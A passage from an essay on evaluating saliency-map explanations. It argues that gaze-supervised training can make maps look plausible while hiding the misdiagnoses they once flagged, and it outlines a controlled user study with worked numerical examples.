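An implausible map can also be useful. If it highlights the corner of an X-ray instead of the lungs, a radiologist has a reason to check the diagnosis. Suppose a network misdiagnoses 20 of 100 scans, and its maps look odd on 12 of those and on 8 of the 80 correct ones. A radiologist who rechecks every scan with an odd map will look at 20 scans and find 12 errors. If gaze training then makes all the maps highlight the lungs without changing any diagnosis, those 12 errors remain, but the maps no longer give the radiologist a reason to recheck them. Losing this warning would do no harm if training had also corrected those diagnoses.

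This use of plausibility depends on a faithful map. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) notes that a plausible map may have nothing to do with the model. For example, software that traces the edges in a photograph will outline the main object without using the model. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, plausible maps were associated with correct answers only when the maps were faithful.

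An unusual map is also only a reason to check the model's answer. As Shen argues, a model may have found valid evidence that people didn't look at, so a reader who rejected every answer with an unusual map would reject some correct ones.

### What a decisive study would compare

To test whether gaze supervision helps people understand a model, researchers could train one classifier without gaze maps, a second with them, and a third with gaze maps shuffled among the inputs. Each participant would work with only one of these classifiers, either with or without its attention maps. After some practice, participants would see an input and the classifier's answer, then predict its answer to an altered input, such as the same X-ray with the hospital's metal token removed. The test would need many cases where the classifier is wrong, because when it is right, participants can predict its answer just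 by knowing the correct one.

Comparing people's predictions with and without maps matters because gaze training might make the classifier itself easier to predict. Suppose people predict the ordinary classifier correctly 60 percent of the time without maps and 72 percent with them, and the gaze-trained classifier 80 percent without maps and 82 percent with them. People would predict the gaze-trained classifier better overall, but its maps would add only 2 of a possible 20 percentage points, a score of 0.10 by the formula of Mayne and colleagues. The ordinary classifier's maps would add 12 of a possible 40, a score of 0.30.

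A further group should see recorded human gaze presented as if it were the classifier's map. These maps would look entirely human but contain no information about the classifier. In a comparable control, Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from another model that had given the same answer, and found that the model's own explanation helped observers more. If participants predicted the gaze-trained classifier's behavior no better with its own maps than with recorded gaze, they would have learned nothing about it from its maps.

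The researchers would also record how confident participants were in each of the classifier's answers, and report confidence separately for right and wrong answers. If the maps raised confidence equally for both, they would have made people more trusting without helping them find the errors.
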